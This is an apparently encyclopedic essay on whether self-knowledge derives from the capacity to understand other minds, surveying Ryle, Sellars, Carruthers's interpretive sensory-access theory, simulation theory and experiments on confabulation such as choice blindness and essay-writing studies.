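# Does self-knowledge come from understanding other minds, or the other way round?

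## The question and the main answers to it

Mindreading means attributing mental states to other people or agents. Psychologists and philosophers also call it theory of mind, mentalizing or folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Tom, whose fright embarrasses Mary and surprises Bill because he believed Tom would try anything. An onlooker who understands this has attributed an emotion to each of the three people and a mistaken belief to Bill.

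People also attribute mental states to themselves. In this debate, metacognition means representing one's own mental states as mental states. Thinking "I believe the shop is shut" is metacognition, but simply believing that the shop is shut is not. Regulating one's own processing is not enough either, since a reader can slow down over a hard sentence without thinking about her own state of mind.

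How self-knowledge relates to the understanding of other minds is an open question. Some theorists hold that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the capacity they use to understand others, called mindreading. Others hold that people already have access to their own minds and draw on it to understand others. A third group holds that neither capacity is the source of the other. The answer bears on the old philosophical question of whether self-knowledge can serve as the foundation for other knowledge, and on the newer question of whether an AI system that is good at modelling people would for that reason also represent itself.

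Most of the argument concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending whose content can be stated in a that-clause, as in "she believes that it is raining". Rimkevičius (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, distinguishes them from sensations such as seeing a green field or feeling that one's legs are crossed. How people know their own sensations is fairly uncontroversial, since hardly anyone now thinks that a person in pain has to work out that she is in pain. Rimkevičius also identifies judgements and decisions as probably basic events. A judgement ends reasoning about what is the case and results in a belief, while a decision ends reasoning about what to do and results in an intention.

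It is much less clear whether she has to work out that she has just decided to leave. If she does, she learns of her decision by self-interpretation, which means inferring one's own mental states from evidence such as behaviour, circumstances, inner speech and feelings. If she doesn't, she learns of it by introspection, which here means any reliable way of learning one's own mental states, other than self-interpretation, that differs in kind from the way one learns other people's.

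### The sweet box

One experiment tests children's understanding of both their own minds and other people's. An adult shows a child a sweet box and asks what is inside, and the child says "sweets". The adult then opens the box, which holds pencils, and asks two questions: what will a friend who hasn't looked inside say is in the box, and what did the child herself think was in it before it was opened? Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington ran a version of this in 1988 with a tube of Smarties, a British brand of sweets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* reports that children who could answer one question tended to be able to answer the other.

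Both questions are false-belief tasks, which test whether a child can say what someone wrongly believes. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983. In its best-known form, a puppet called Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves the room, and a second puppet, Anne, moves it. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The belief has to be false because, if the toy were still where Sally left it, a child could answer correctly by saying where the toy is, without considering what Sally believes. Once the toy has moved, a child who doesn't distinguish Sally's belief from their own will say that she will look in the new place. Most children start to pass at around four. In the self version of the sweet-box task, the child has to report their own earlier false belief instead of someone else's.

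Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, divide mindreading skills into detecting and reasoning, whether the target is oneself or someone else. Detecting is attributing current mental states to someone. Reasoning is using information about a person's mental states, usually along with other information, to predict her past and future mental states, her behaviour and her environment. For example, one might detect that a woman wants ice cream and thinks the corner shop is the nearest place to get it, and then reason that she will go there.

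The sweet-box question about the friend requires reasoning, since the child has to get from what the friend would believe to what he would say. The question about herself concerns a belief she no longer holds. Nichols and Stich define detecting as covering current states only, so the child must either remember an attribution she made at the time or reason her way back to one. She also said "sweets" out loud, so anyone else in the room could answer the question. A correct answer is therefore no evidence of privileged access, which is information about one's own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence would lack. A wrong answer may be more informative. A child who heard herself say "sweets" a minute ago and now insists that she thought "pencils" has trouble with something, whether false belief, memory or the wording of the question.

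A person can detect mental states or reason about them, and can do either for herself or for others. Theorists disagree more about some of these four operations than about others. Nichols and Stich think that only detecting one's own states needs a separate mechanism. Even someone with perfect access to her present desire for ice cream would need general knowledge about people to predict that a third helping will put her off it. The main dispute is about how a person detects her own current attitudes.

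### From Descartes to the myth of Jones

The traditional answer is that a person detects her own mental states directly. Descartes argued that he knew his own mental states "first and best", as *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* puts it. That paper reconstructs the argument that did most to unsettle the traditional view. Locke agreed that people know their own minds quite differently from the way they know other minds, and he described a "reflexion" by which the mind observes its own operations. Descartes held that concepts such as thought are innate, supplied by God, while the empiricists who followed him held that a person abstracts them from instances in her own experience.

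In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle criticized the traditional view that the mind is constantly aware of everything it does and can also inspect its own workings at will, both supposedly without error. He called this a theory of "twofold Privileged Access". Ryle objected that people often mistake their own states. They deny in good faith that they are irritated, for example, which would be impossible if every mental state came with knowledge of itself. He also argued that if awareness accompanies every mental act, then that awareness needs a further awareness, and so on without end, unless some part of the mind goes unnoticed. Deliberate introspection would require attending to two things at once, and Ryle thought that much of what passes for it is prompt memory, as when people catch themselves daydreaming shortly after the daydream has begun. These are good arguments against infallible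 access, but they are much weaker against the view that introspection is a fallible inner mechanism that is usually right, which is all that most of its present-day defenders claim.

Ryle proposed that people find out about themselves in principle the same way they find out about others. A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy or witty by following his work, hearing his excuses and comparing him with other pupils, and it makes no important difference if the teacher is that pupil. He then has more data, but also has the disadvantage of examining himself. Ryle wrote that the remaining differences between self-knowledge and knowledge of others "are not all in favour of self-knowledge".

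The view that people learn their own minds by watching their own behaviour is easy to refute. A person can sit still, do a sum in her head and then explain how she did it, and Nichols and Stich find it absurd to suppose that she inferred the explanation from her behaviour. Rimkevičius doubts that Ryle or anyone else held so extreme a view. Ryle's self-observing pupil, after all, has a source of evidence that no teacher has, his own "unspoken soliloquies". Later theories of self-interpretation rely heavily on that source.

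Wilfrid Sellars, in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", tried to explain the origin of mental concepts. He imagined human ancestors whose language describes only public objects and public behaviour. They can also discuss what their words mean and when a sentence is true, and they have learned to build rough theories that explain observable things by unobservable ones, but they have no notion of an inner thought. One of them, Jones, notices that his fellows behave intelligently even when they are not talking. To explain this, he supposes that overt speech is the end of a process that begins inside each person with something like silent speech, and that this process can also occur without overt speech. Jones therefore posits thoughts to explain behaviour, much as physicists posit unobservable particles, and he models them on speech. He later posits sense impressions, which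 he models on the objects that people perceive.

Jones then teaches the theory to his neighbours. At first they apply it to themselves as they do to one another, by observing what they say and do, but with training they learn to report their own thoughts without consulting their behaviour. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates the story as the conditional claim that people with certain conceptual resources would acquire a concept they had lacked if they learned a certain theory and went through a certain training. Sellars needed only this conditional to argue that there is a coherent alternative to concepts that are inborn or drawn from one's own experience. He did not have to claim that history or childhood went this way. His critics have replied that the story is incoherent, or too far-fetched to take seriously, since it is hard to imagine people who can discuss what an utterance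 means but have no idea that anyone thinks. Even if the story survives those objections, it shows only that people could acquire the concept this way. Psychologists took up the question of whether real children resemble Jones's neighbours. Nichols and Stich trace the theory-theory to Sellars's essay. On this view, people attribute mental states to themselves and others by inference from a body of knowledge about how minds work.

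### Four models

In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) compares four accounts of how mindreading (understanding other minds) relates to metacognition (understanding one's own). Three of them accept introspection for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. He defends the fourth, which does not.

In Nichols and Stich's two-mechanisms model, a child in the sweet-box experiment works out her friend's belief from general knowledge about minds, but she knows what she herself believes at any moment through a separate mechanism. A second model has one mechanism with two modes of access. This mechanism contains the concepts of belief and desire and makes all the attributions, but it receives information about other people through perception and about the child's own attitudes through a private inner channel.

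According to Alvin Goldman's simulation theory, metacognition comes first, and the child starts from access to her own mental states. To work out what her friend believes about the closed box, she imagines seeing it for the first time, notes the belief she forms in that pretence, and attributes it to her friend. Carruthers holds that mindreading comes first and that a single system handles both tasks, with no separate inner access to attitudes such as beliefs. The child interprets herself with the same faculty she uses on her friend, but she has more evidence about herself, including her own inner speech and imagery.

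The models come apart over dissociations, cases in which one capacity fails while the other remains intact.

| Model | Mindreading fails, self-attribution of attitudes survives | Self-attribution of attitudes fails, mindreading survives |
|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | Possible | Possible |
| One mechanism, two modes of access | Not if the shared mechanism itself fails | Possible, if only the inner channel fails |
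| Metacognition prior | Possible, if the capacity to simulate fails | Not possible |
| Mindreading prior | Not possible | Not possible, apart from minor differences |

A person who had lost all ability to understand other people's beliefs but could still report her own would count against Carruthers. She would also count against the view that there is a single mechanism with two channels, unless her impairment affected only how she took in other people's behaviour. A person with the opposite profile would count against both Carruthers and Goldman. Researchers have looked for the first profile in autism and the second in schizophrenia, but they disagree about what they found.

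Real tests would be less clear-cut than the table suggests. Carruthers accepts that people can introspect their perceptions and mental images, so his view allows for someone who misjudges other people's beliefs but reliably reports her own pains. A test case therefore has to involve attitudes. It also has to involve detecting them, because on Nichols and Stich's model a person with damaged mindreading should have trouble predicting her own future behaviour too. The bottom right-hand cell is also less decisive than it looks. Someone who lost her inner speech and imagery would have less evidence about herself but as much as before about others, so a defender of the mindreading-prior model could attribute a modest loss of self-knowledge to poor evidence, while a rival would attribute it to a broken inner channel.

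### Four senses of "first"

"Prior" can mean at least four things in this debate, and writers shift between them. In the evolutionary sense, the prior capacity is the one that natural selection favoured first. Carruthers holds that the mindreading faculty evolved for attributing mental states to others and that people then applied it to themselves. Rimkevičius, who defends Carruthers's theory, points out that its account of how the faculty works today could be true even if this history were false.

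Priority in childhood is a matter of which ability appears earlier. Despite its name, the mindreading-prior model implies that a child should become able to attribute a given attitude to herself and to others at about the same time, because on this model a single faculty does both. Simulation theory implies that a child who cannot yet attribute an attitude to herself cannot attribute it to anyone else. Rimkevičius adds that, on simulation theory, a child who can attribute an attitude to herself should also be able to attribute it to others. This seems too strong, since she might know her own beliefs well before she could imagine having someone else's.

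The order of processing concerns what happens each time an adult attributes a mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moderate form of simulation theory in which a person generates pretend states, attributes them to herself and then projects them onto the other person, so every act of mindreading includes a step of self-attribution. The mindreading-prior model holds that a person uses the same interpretive faculty to read her own mind and other minds, but it does not require her to read another mind before reading her own.

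The last kind of priority concerns the source of mental concepts, which is the subject of Sellars's story. Jones's neighbours get the concept of a thought from explaining one another's behaviour, but once trained they report their own thoughts without inference. Other minds come first as the source of the concept, but not in the order of processing. A theorist could accept all of this and still agree with Nichols and Stich about the mechanism in adults. Evidence about one kind of priority therefore doesn't apply to another without further argument. Carruthers, whose own model has "prior" in its name, argues that data from childhood don't help in choosing among the four models.

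## Self-knowledge as mindreading turned on oneself

Alison Gopnik, who ran the Smarties version of the sweet-box experiment with Janet Astington, took Ryle's idea into psychology. In *How we know our minds*, Gopnik (1993) argued that adults infer their own mental states as they do other people's, although they generally suppose that they know their own directly from experience. Many three-year-olds are wrong about what they thought a moment ago, and they have similar trouble with what others think. At about four, they start to treat mental states as representations of the world that can be wrong, and this changes how they understand both their own minds and other people's. On Gopnik's account, a child develops a theory of how minds work and applies it to everybody, including herself.

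She explained the illusion by comparing self-knowledge with expertise. Experts often seem to see directly what they are actually inferring. A strong chess player sees at a glance that the king is in danger, while a beginner would have to work through the moves. Adults have had decades of practice at interpreting themselves and may no longer notice that they are doing it.

Practice can speed up an inference, but it can't supply the evidence, and the chess player still has to look at the board. The objection that a person can sit still and report her thoughts therefore counts against Gopnik's view, as it did against the crudest reading of Ryle. A woman who hasn't moved for five minutes can say that she was planning a holiday, although she has done nothing from which anyone could infer it. Gopnik allowed that people may sense some inner activity, which she called a "Cartesian buzz", but the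 woman couldn't tell from a buzz whether she had been planning a holiday or regretting one. If she knows her thoughts by interpreting herself, she must have much richer evidence than that.

### What the mindreading system receives

Peter Carruthers developed his interpretive sensory-access theory at length in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*, an essay on the book, he holds that a single faculty underlies both mindreading and self-knowledge, and that it always has to interpret attitudes because it has only sensory access to them.

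The theory relies on an idea that many cognitive scientists accept for other reasons. When a person attends to a sight or a sound, her brain makes the resulting perception available to many of its systems at once, including those for memory, reasoning, emotion and planning. Psychologists call this global broadcasting. The brain broadcasts mental images in the same way, and Carruthers counts inner speech as a kind of image, since a person who talks silently to herself in some sense hears the words. The mindreading system must also receive these broadcasts, because it cannot interpret other people without perceptions of their faces and speech.

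According to Carruthers, the mindreading system's only information about a person's own current attitudes comes from perceptions, images, inner speech and feelings. It never receives a judgement or a decision, so it has to infer these, which it does quickly and unconsciously, using what it has stored about people in general and that person in particular.

Suppose a man reading in his living room decides to fetch a book from his study. His brain broadcasts an image of the book lying on his desk, perhaps the silent words "it must be upstairs", and then the feeling of getting out of his chair, but not the decision itself. He also remembers that he was trying to recall a quotation. His mindreading system infers from these that he is going to get the book. His wife, who sees him stand up and head for the door, may infer that he is going to make tea. The theory holds that husband and wife are making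 the same kind of inference, and that he does it better because he has more evidence.

Judgements work the same way. Someone asks the man when the Battle of Hastings took place, and he hears himself say "1066", aloud or silently. The number alone doesn't show what he has judged, since he might be guessing or remembering part of a telephone number. But he has also heard the question, the number came to him easily, and he feels confident, so his mindreading system infers that he has judged that the battle took place in 1066. He needs this inference only to know that he believes something about the date, since his memory supplied the date itself.

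A natural objection is that the silent sentence is the thought, so a person who is aware of the sentence is aware of the thought. Peters (2013), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, a largely sympathetic review of the book, reports Carruthers's answer with the example of a smoker who says to himself "I'll stop smoking". A decision settles what to do and leads to action. The sentence does neither unless the smoker also understands the words, takes them to apply to himself and has decided to carry them out, so it is at most a sign of the decision. On a less demanding standard, a person might decide by saying such a sentence to himself when he also has suitable wishes, such as the wish to keep his word. He would then have introspective access to some of his decisions, and part of the dispute would be about the meaning of "decision".

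Carruthers's view can explain why people talk to themselves, which is otherwise puzzling. Speech normally informs a listener of what the speaker means, but a speaker who already knows what she means learns nothing by telling herself. *Why Do We Talk To Ourselves?* (2020) proposes that people typically don't know what they mean to communicate until they have spoken, and treats this as one case of a wider lack of direct access to their own minds. Another possible explanation is that people talk to themselves to hold a thought in memory, which they could do even if they already knew what the thought was.

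The woman planning her holiday is now easy to account for, because she pictured a beach, told herself that the ferry leaves on Friday, and briefly felt worried about the cost. A harder case would be a person who knew what she was thinking without an image, word or feeling of this kind. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has looked for such cases by giving people a beeper that goes off at unpredictable times and asking them to report what they were experiencing just before each beep. Some report "unsymbolised thinking", meaning a definite thought without words or images.

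Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, reviews Carruthers's response to these reports. Carruthers replies that some images may have come just before or after the sampled moment, and that the beep may have driven others out of memory. The reports also vary, since some people never describe unsymbolised thinking and others later take back what they said. This response is reasonable, but if a defender of the theory can always suppose that the person forgot an image, reports of imageless thought can hardly count against the theory, nor can their absence count in its favour. A better test would use situations in which people have few outward cues. The philosopher Georges Rey argued that without non-sensory awareness, people in a meditative state should be unreliable about their own thoughts. In a pilot study, Hurlburt and colleagues sampled the experience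 of people resting in a brain scanner and found no shortage of images and other sensory experience. Rimkevičius thinks the sample is too small to support much.

A commentator on Carruthers's essay raised a different objection. When a woman silently says "university fees should not rise" and concludes that she believes it, she relies on the general fact that she usually believes what she says to herself. The commentator argued that to establish this fact, she must at some point have checked her inner speech against her beliefs, which requires direct access to them. The objection would be serious if the theory described a conscious argument that each person must be able to justify, but Carruthers describes an unconscious process, which could be reliable without her having checked it. She could also have learned the connection from other people, whose later behaviour shows that they generally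 believe what they sincerely say.

### Why it would still feel direct

Joe, the other patients described below, and ordinary people are all convinced that they simply know what they think. If they are always interpreting themselves, they ought to notice it sometimes, as they do when a colleague says "great idea" and they wonder whether she meant it. Carruthers proposes that the mindreading system contains two rules of inference that hide the process. Under these rules, if someone thinks she is in a mental state, the system infers that she is, and if she thinks she is not in it, the system infers that she is not.

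These rules are useful shortcuts for understanding what people say about themselves. A man who says he is hungry usually is, and checking would waste time. But when a person applies the rules to herself, they leave no room for error or ignorance, so she is baffled by the suggestion that she might be wrong about what she believes. The rules also affect how she hears her own inner speech. She notices that she is interpreting a colleague's remark because her mindreading system allows for irony and deceit, and prompts her to stop and think when the first interpretation looks doubtful. She interprets her own inner speech too, but doesn't notice because the system works on the assumption that it has direct access to her mind, and accepts the first interpretation.

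Gopnik's expertise and Carruthers's two rules are different explanations of why self-knowledge feels direct, and both could be true. Neither is evidence that people lack introspection, but each removes a reason for believing in it, since self-knowledge would feel direct whether or not it was. Carruthers also argues that the simpler explanation, that self-knowledge feels direct because it is, does less well at explaining why so many philosophers have believed that error about it is impossible. Finding that their self-reports were generally reliable would not give people grounds for that belief. Vision is generally reliable too, and philosophers have often been sceptical about it.

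According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers predicted that the belief in direct access would be universal among humans. The prediction led to a pilot study with the anthropologist Clark Barrett and to five further studies of people's intuitions by Benjamin Kozuch and Shaun Nichols. But a universal belief would not decide between the theories, because those who accept introspection also expect it.

### Sincere mistakes

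Carruthers therefore relies mainly on confabulation, in which a person sincerely reports a mental state or a reason that she did not have. The most vivid cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. An experimenter can show these patients a word so that it reaches only the right hemisphere and not the left, which usually controls speech. Peters recounts one of Michael Gazzaniga's experiments, in which a patient called Joe was shown the instruction "walk!" this way. Joe got up and left the testing van. When asked why, he promptly said that he wanted to get a Coke from the house.

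Joe answered as readily as anyone would. Carruthers infers that other people might also be making up their intentions without noticing, and that the feeling of direct access should not count as evidence until there is independent evidence that we have such access. But Joe's case is weak evidence that the rest of us lack introspection. The cause of his action lay in his right hemisphere, and his left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had no access to it. Even an introspective mechanism in the left hemisphere could not have detected that cause, so Joe might have relied on interpretation instead.

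In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment on people with intact brains. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%), so position had a large effect. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit, the weave or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

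Nichols and Stich can naturally reply that the shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, not about whether they preferred it. They distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. Working out what caused a preference is reasoning, and on their model a person does that with the same general knowledge of people that she uses on others. Errors about the causes of preferences are therefore what we should expect if the two-mechanisms model is right. To refute it, Carruthers needs evidence of people being wrong about which attitudes they have.

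Carruthers offers several possible examples. In a 1992 experiment by Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues, people chose whether to move their left or right index finger while a magnetic coil stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement. When they responded quickly, the stimulation biased which finger they moved, but they felt they had chosen freely. Carruthers thinks they credited themselves with decisions they never made. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and the experimenters' accomplice moved a computer mouse together over a picture of small objects. When the participant heard the name of an object shortly before the accomplice forced the mouse to stop at it, the participant was more inclined to say he had meant to stop there.

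Neither experiment is as damaging as it looks. The magnetic pulse may have influenced the decision instead of bypassing it, in which case people who said they had decided were right. Two people had their hands on the mouse, which makes it hard to tell who stopped it. Rimkevičius, who defends Carruthers's theory, concedes that both studies may have too many methodological problems to support his conclusions. He puts more trust in two later studies, one by Jay Olson and colleagues, who used deception and stage magic, and one by Alexander Schlegel and colleagues, who used hypnosis. In both, people denied making decisions they had made. These findings are good evidence that people can fail to notice their own decisions, but they don't support the other half of Carruthers's claim, that people report decisions when they made none.

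Rimkevičius cites choice blindness in support of something close to that second half. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than about a quarter even when later suspicions were counted as generously as possible. Many gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

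These people made one decision and then confirmed a different one, so they were wrong about the decision itself and not just its cause. Still, the decision was over by the time they described it, and introspection as Nichols and Stich conceive it detects current states. The man with the switched photograph had forgotten which face he chose, but he may have known that he liked the face in front of him.

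Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg avoided this difficulty in 2012 by testing present opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two of them. A person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor private communications now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Someone with a settled belief about surveillance and direct access to it ought to have noticed that the sheet contradicted it. But some participants may have had no settled belief and made up their minds as they talked.

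### The essay experiments

Carruthers argues in most detail about experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. A student who opposes higher tuition fees, for example, writes in favour of them. The experimenters lead some students to think they have little choice, perhaps by reminding them that they agreed to take part, and others to think they are writing freely, perhaps by having them sign a statement saying so at the top of the page. Afterwards everybody answers a questionnaire about fees. Only those who think they chose freely shift, and they may go from strong opposition to weak opposition or even mild support. The two groups typically argue equally well, so the students can't simply have persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

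In further experiments, people who freely choose to write the essay feel bad until they express an opinion closer to what they wrote. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students who had rated it as important call it unimportant and then report the same opposition to fees as before, so they take whichever way of feeling better comes first. People who write what they believe also shift the opinion they express if the experimenters convince them that their essay will do harm. This suggests that the discomfort comes from having freely done something bad, not from inconsistency.

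Carruthers explains all this by self-interpretation. The student's mindreading system interprets her as having freely done something bad, so she feels bad. When she gets the questionnaire, she rehearses possible answers and picks the one that feels right, which is the one that makes her action look less bad. She then hears herself say that she doesn't much mind higher fees, believes it and feels better. If she had direct access to her real opinion, the question would have brought it to mind and she would have known she was lying, which should have made her feel worse.

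The obvious alternative is that she really changes her mind and reports her new opinion correctly. Carruthers answers that people don't change their opinions in these experiments unless they get the chance to express them, and that there is no plausible mechanism by which asking about a belief would create a new one. Responses to the importance question support the first point well, since students who used that way out kept their old opinion. The second point is weaker because few people have a rating on a seven-point scale stored in memory, so they may have to form a judgement to answer. Discomfort could distort that judgement as they form it, and they could then report it accurately.

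The experiments are therefore good evidence that what people say about their present attitudes depends on how they feel and how they interpret what they have just done. This goes beyond mistakes about causes, and Nichols and Stich can't dismiss it with their distinction between detecting and reasoning. But concluding that people learn their attitudes only through interpretation requires assuming that a student with direct access would have found a belief she already held.

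### One method or two

Alvin Goldman, the simulation theorist, accepts that people sometimes interpret themselves. He thinks they also introspect, and that confabulation occurs when they use the wrong method or have nothing to introspect. A theory with two methods can accommodate almost any mistake, because its defenders can attribute successes to introspection and failures to interpretation. Carruthers complains that neither Goldman nor Nichols and Stich have given a principled account of when people use each method. Many confabulations concern ordinary thoughts that people should have been paying attention to, which is where introspection ought to work if it ever does.

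Goldman could offer at least a partial principle, that people introspect their current states and interpret when they have to explain a cause or reconstruct a past state. This would explain the mistakes made by Joe, the shoppers and the people with the switched photographs, but not, or not clearly, those made by the essay writers and the people with reversed opinions. So the complaint has force, but it applies to fewer experiments than the size of the literature suggests. The commentator on Carruthers's essay also observed that evidence of mistakes, even many mistakes, doesn't show that people are as unreliable about their own minds as about other people's. Carruthers can accept this, since on his theory people have more evidence about themselves, but he needs to show that their mistakes about themselves have the same pattern as their mistakes about others.

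Rimkevičius cites the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported in 1967 that people often explain their own attitudes much as they explain other people in similar circumstances. This is some evidence that people use a single interpretive faculty for both. But the same result would occur if people also had a separate way of knowing their own minds and were using the interpretive method in the situations Bem studied.

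Other philosophers explain the mistakes socially. Rey suggests that people confabulate because an experimenter has put them under pressure to say something. Sophie Keeling suggests that they want to fulfil an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably, by giving their reasons. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers replies to Rey that experimenters usually try hard to minimize such pressure. Against Keeling, Rimkevičius points out that people also misidentify mere causes of their attitudes, which they have no such obligation to know. He adds that a desire to give reasons could influence a mindreading system. Keeling's proposal therefore competes with Carruthers's only as an account of why people misinterpret themselves.

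Peters raises a problem for this view by asking why some people don't confabulate. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that makes complex, purposeful movements they can't control. One woman at dinner with her parents watched in dismay as her left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth. Such patients acknowledge that the hand is their own but insist that they didn't intend what it did. Patients with utilization behaviour also act without control, yet they find nothing odd in it. They might brush their teeth in a doctor's office, for example, because someone has put a toothbrush in front of them. If both groups learn their intentions by interpreting their behaviour, why do they reach opposite conclusions about very similar behaviour?

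Carruthers could say that mindreading is intact in people with an anarchic hand and damaged in people with utilization behaviour, and Peters finds some evidence for this. But one patient had an anarchic left hand and utilization behaviour in the right, and only the left hand troubled him. His mindreading system can't have been both intact and damaged. Perhaps it received different information about each hand, such as a feeling of effort or an image that accompanied only one hand's movement. Peters thinks this is less plausible than damage to mindreading. Rimkevičius grants that the case is difficult but points out that a broken introspective mechanism would explain it no better, since it too would have to fail for only one hand. A single patient is weak evidence for either view.

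Rimkevičius concludes that, ten years on, defenders of the theory can reasonably answer each of the challenges. He means that the theory is consistent with the evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying the evidence rules out its rivals. He thinks the most important new support comes from studies of autism, and the most important new challenge from studies of great apes.

### The by-product argument

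The challenge from apes matters because part of the case for the theory is evolutionary. Natural selection would favour mindreading because social animals gain a great deal by predicting what others will do, whether to compete or to cooperate with them. Once an animal has a system for interpreting behaviour and speech, it can apply that system to its own. Self-knowledge is then a by-product and needs no evolutionary explanation of its own. Anyone who believes in a separate faculty of introspection has to explain what it evolved to do.

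The usual answer is that introspection evolved for self-control, since a creature that can monitor its own reasoning and learning can correct them. Carruthers argues that people have little direct control over these processes. As Rimkevičius explains, people control their learning through actions such as repeating a list of words, and they judge whether they have learned the list by how easily the words come to mind. Angela Duckworth and colleagues have since argued that self-control generally depends more on arranging one's situation than on effort. For example, people who successfully resist cake tend not to keep it in the house. If people manage their own minds in these indirect ways, a faculty that gave them direct knowledge of their minds would have had little use.

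But knowledge can be useful without direct control. A sailor can't control the wind but does better if she knows where it is blowing from. Similarly, someone who knew directly that she was undecided could ask for advice, and someone who knew that she wanted the cake could leave it in the shop. Carruthers replies, according to Rimkevičius, that theorists in the field usually assume that direct self-knowledge evolved to improve control of one's attitudes. This reply works against theorists who make that assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is right. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism is also so simple that even a small benefit might have been enough for it to evolve.

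Recent work on apes complicates the history further. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported in 2016 that great apes look in anticipation to where someone with a false belief will go, and David Buttelmann and colleagues reported in 2017 that apes take such beliefs into account when they help. If so, apes attribute false beliefs to others, but there is no evidence that they attribute them to themselves. If self-knowledge came free with mindreading, one would expect them to do both. Rimkevičius suggests that evolution may have taken time to repurpose the mindreading system. This is possible, but it gives away some of the argument's appeal, because a capacity that needs further evolution is no longer quite a free by-product. (Other researchers have argued from animals' apparent monitoring of their own uncertainty that self-knowledge came first.)

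A defender could instead say that the further step takes place in each childhood. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* (2024) argues that children first direct social skills at others, then turn them on themselves under pressure from caregivers and peers who communicate with them. Apes don't face this pressure, since no one asks them what they were thinking. Self-knowledge would then still depend on mindreading, but also on a particular kind of upbringing, and the account would rely much less on the evolutionary argument.

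### Carruthers since 2011

Carruthers has kept the core of the theory. In *On knowing your own beliefs* (2013), he defended it against philosophers who hold that having a belief partly consists in knowing that one has it. He has since helped Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) test it experimentally in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. In 2009 he had argued that data from childhood could not help decide between the theories, but by 2011 he counted the joint development of self-knowledge and mindreading among his six main predictions, which made the theory easier to test.

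In *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers (2025) counts inner speech, memory search and even mind-wandering as things that people actively do, but not judgements and decisions. *Mental actions*, his post about the book, illustrates this with an experiment in which a person watches moving dots and presses one key if they drift right and another if they drift left. Activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, one for each key, and the decision is the moment when one group reaches a threshold. That moment has no significant duration, and the person doesn't control it. One reader reasonably asked whether such simple choices are a good model for decisions in general. Even if they are, a person might still be able to detect a threshold-crossing that she doesn't control, so the account of decisions fits the theory of self-knowledge but doesn't prove it.

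The same book also gives everyday cases of self-interpretation. Carruthers notes in *Which actions?* that a professional tennis player begins his return before he is conscious of where the serve is going. Afterwards, the player may say that he saw topspin coming and decided to play down the line. He is describing a decision that would have been sensible and mistaking it for a memory.

The newest idea concerns cases where people make up their minds, as when a juror weighs the evidence and concludes that the defendant is guilty. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, argues that in many such cases she has formed an intention to think and act as if the defendant were guilty, rather than a belief that the defendant is guilty. Later she may remember having made up her mind, come to believe that she holds that belief, and act accordingly because she wants to be consistent. If that is right, a person's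 view of her own beliefs can be mistaken at first and still predict what she does, because she acts to match it. The general reliability of self-reports would then be weaker evidence for introspection than it seems, since some of them would be reliable only because people make them come true.

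## Knowing other minds by simulating them from one's own

Alvin Goldman argues that understanding other minds depends on self-knowledge. On his simulation theory, people can use their own minds as models of other people's only because they can introspect the results. If Carruthers is right that nobody can introspect attitudes, Goldman's account fails for beliefs and decisions, which most of the argument is about.

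Goldman builds on the everyday idea that we can predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their place. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's move can imagine sitting on the other side of the board and consider what she would play. She doesn't need general knowledge of how people choose chess moves, because she can use her own mind to choose one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theory holds that people likewise don't need to store information about how other minds work, because they can simulate them. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the theory in separate articles in 1986, in opposition to the theory-theory, and Goldman took it up in 1989.

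Normally a person's decision-making turns her real beliefs and desires into a decision, and she acts on it. Simulation theorists suppose that she can also take it "off-line", giving it imagined beliefs and desires to produce an imagined decision that she doesn't act on. Under the Encyclopedia's working definition of simulation, the simulated state must resemble the state it simulates and must come from reusing the kind of mechanism that produces the real one. Someone who had read hundreds of books about chess players might calculate what an opponent would decide and get the same answer, but she would be applying a theory rather than simulating.

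Visual imagination provides good evidence that brains reuse mechanisms in this way. It uses some of the same brain areas as sight, and some patients who ignore the left half of what they see also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. There is much less direct evidence that people can reuse the mechanisms that form their beliefs. Simulation theorists point out that imagined beliefs support the same inferences as real ones. A person who imagines that Rome is in France, and knows that people in France speak French, will imagine that Romans speak French.

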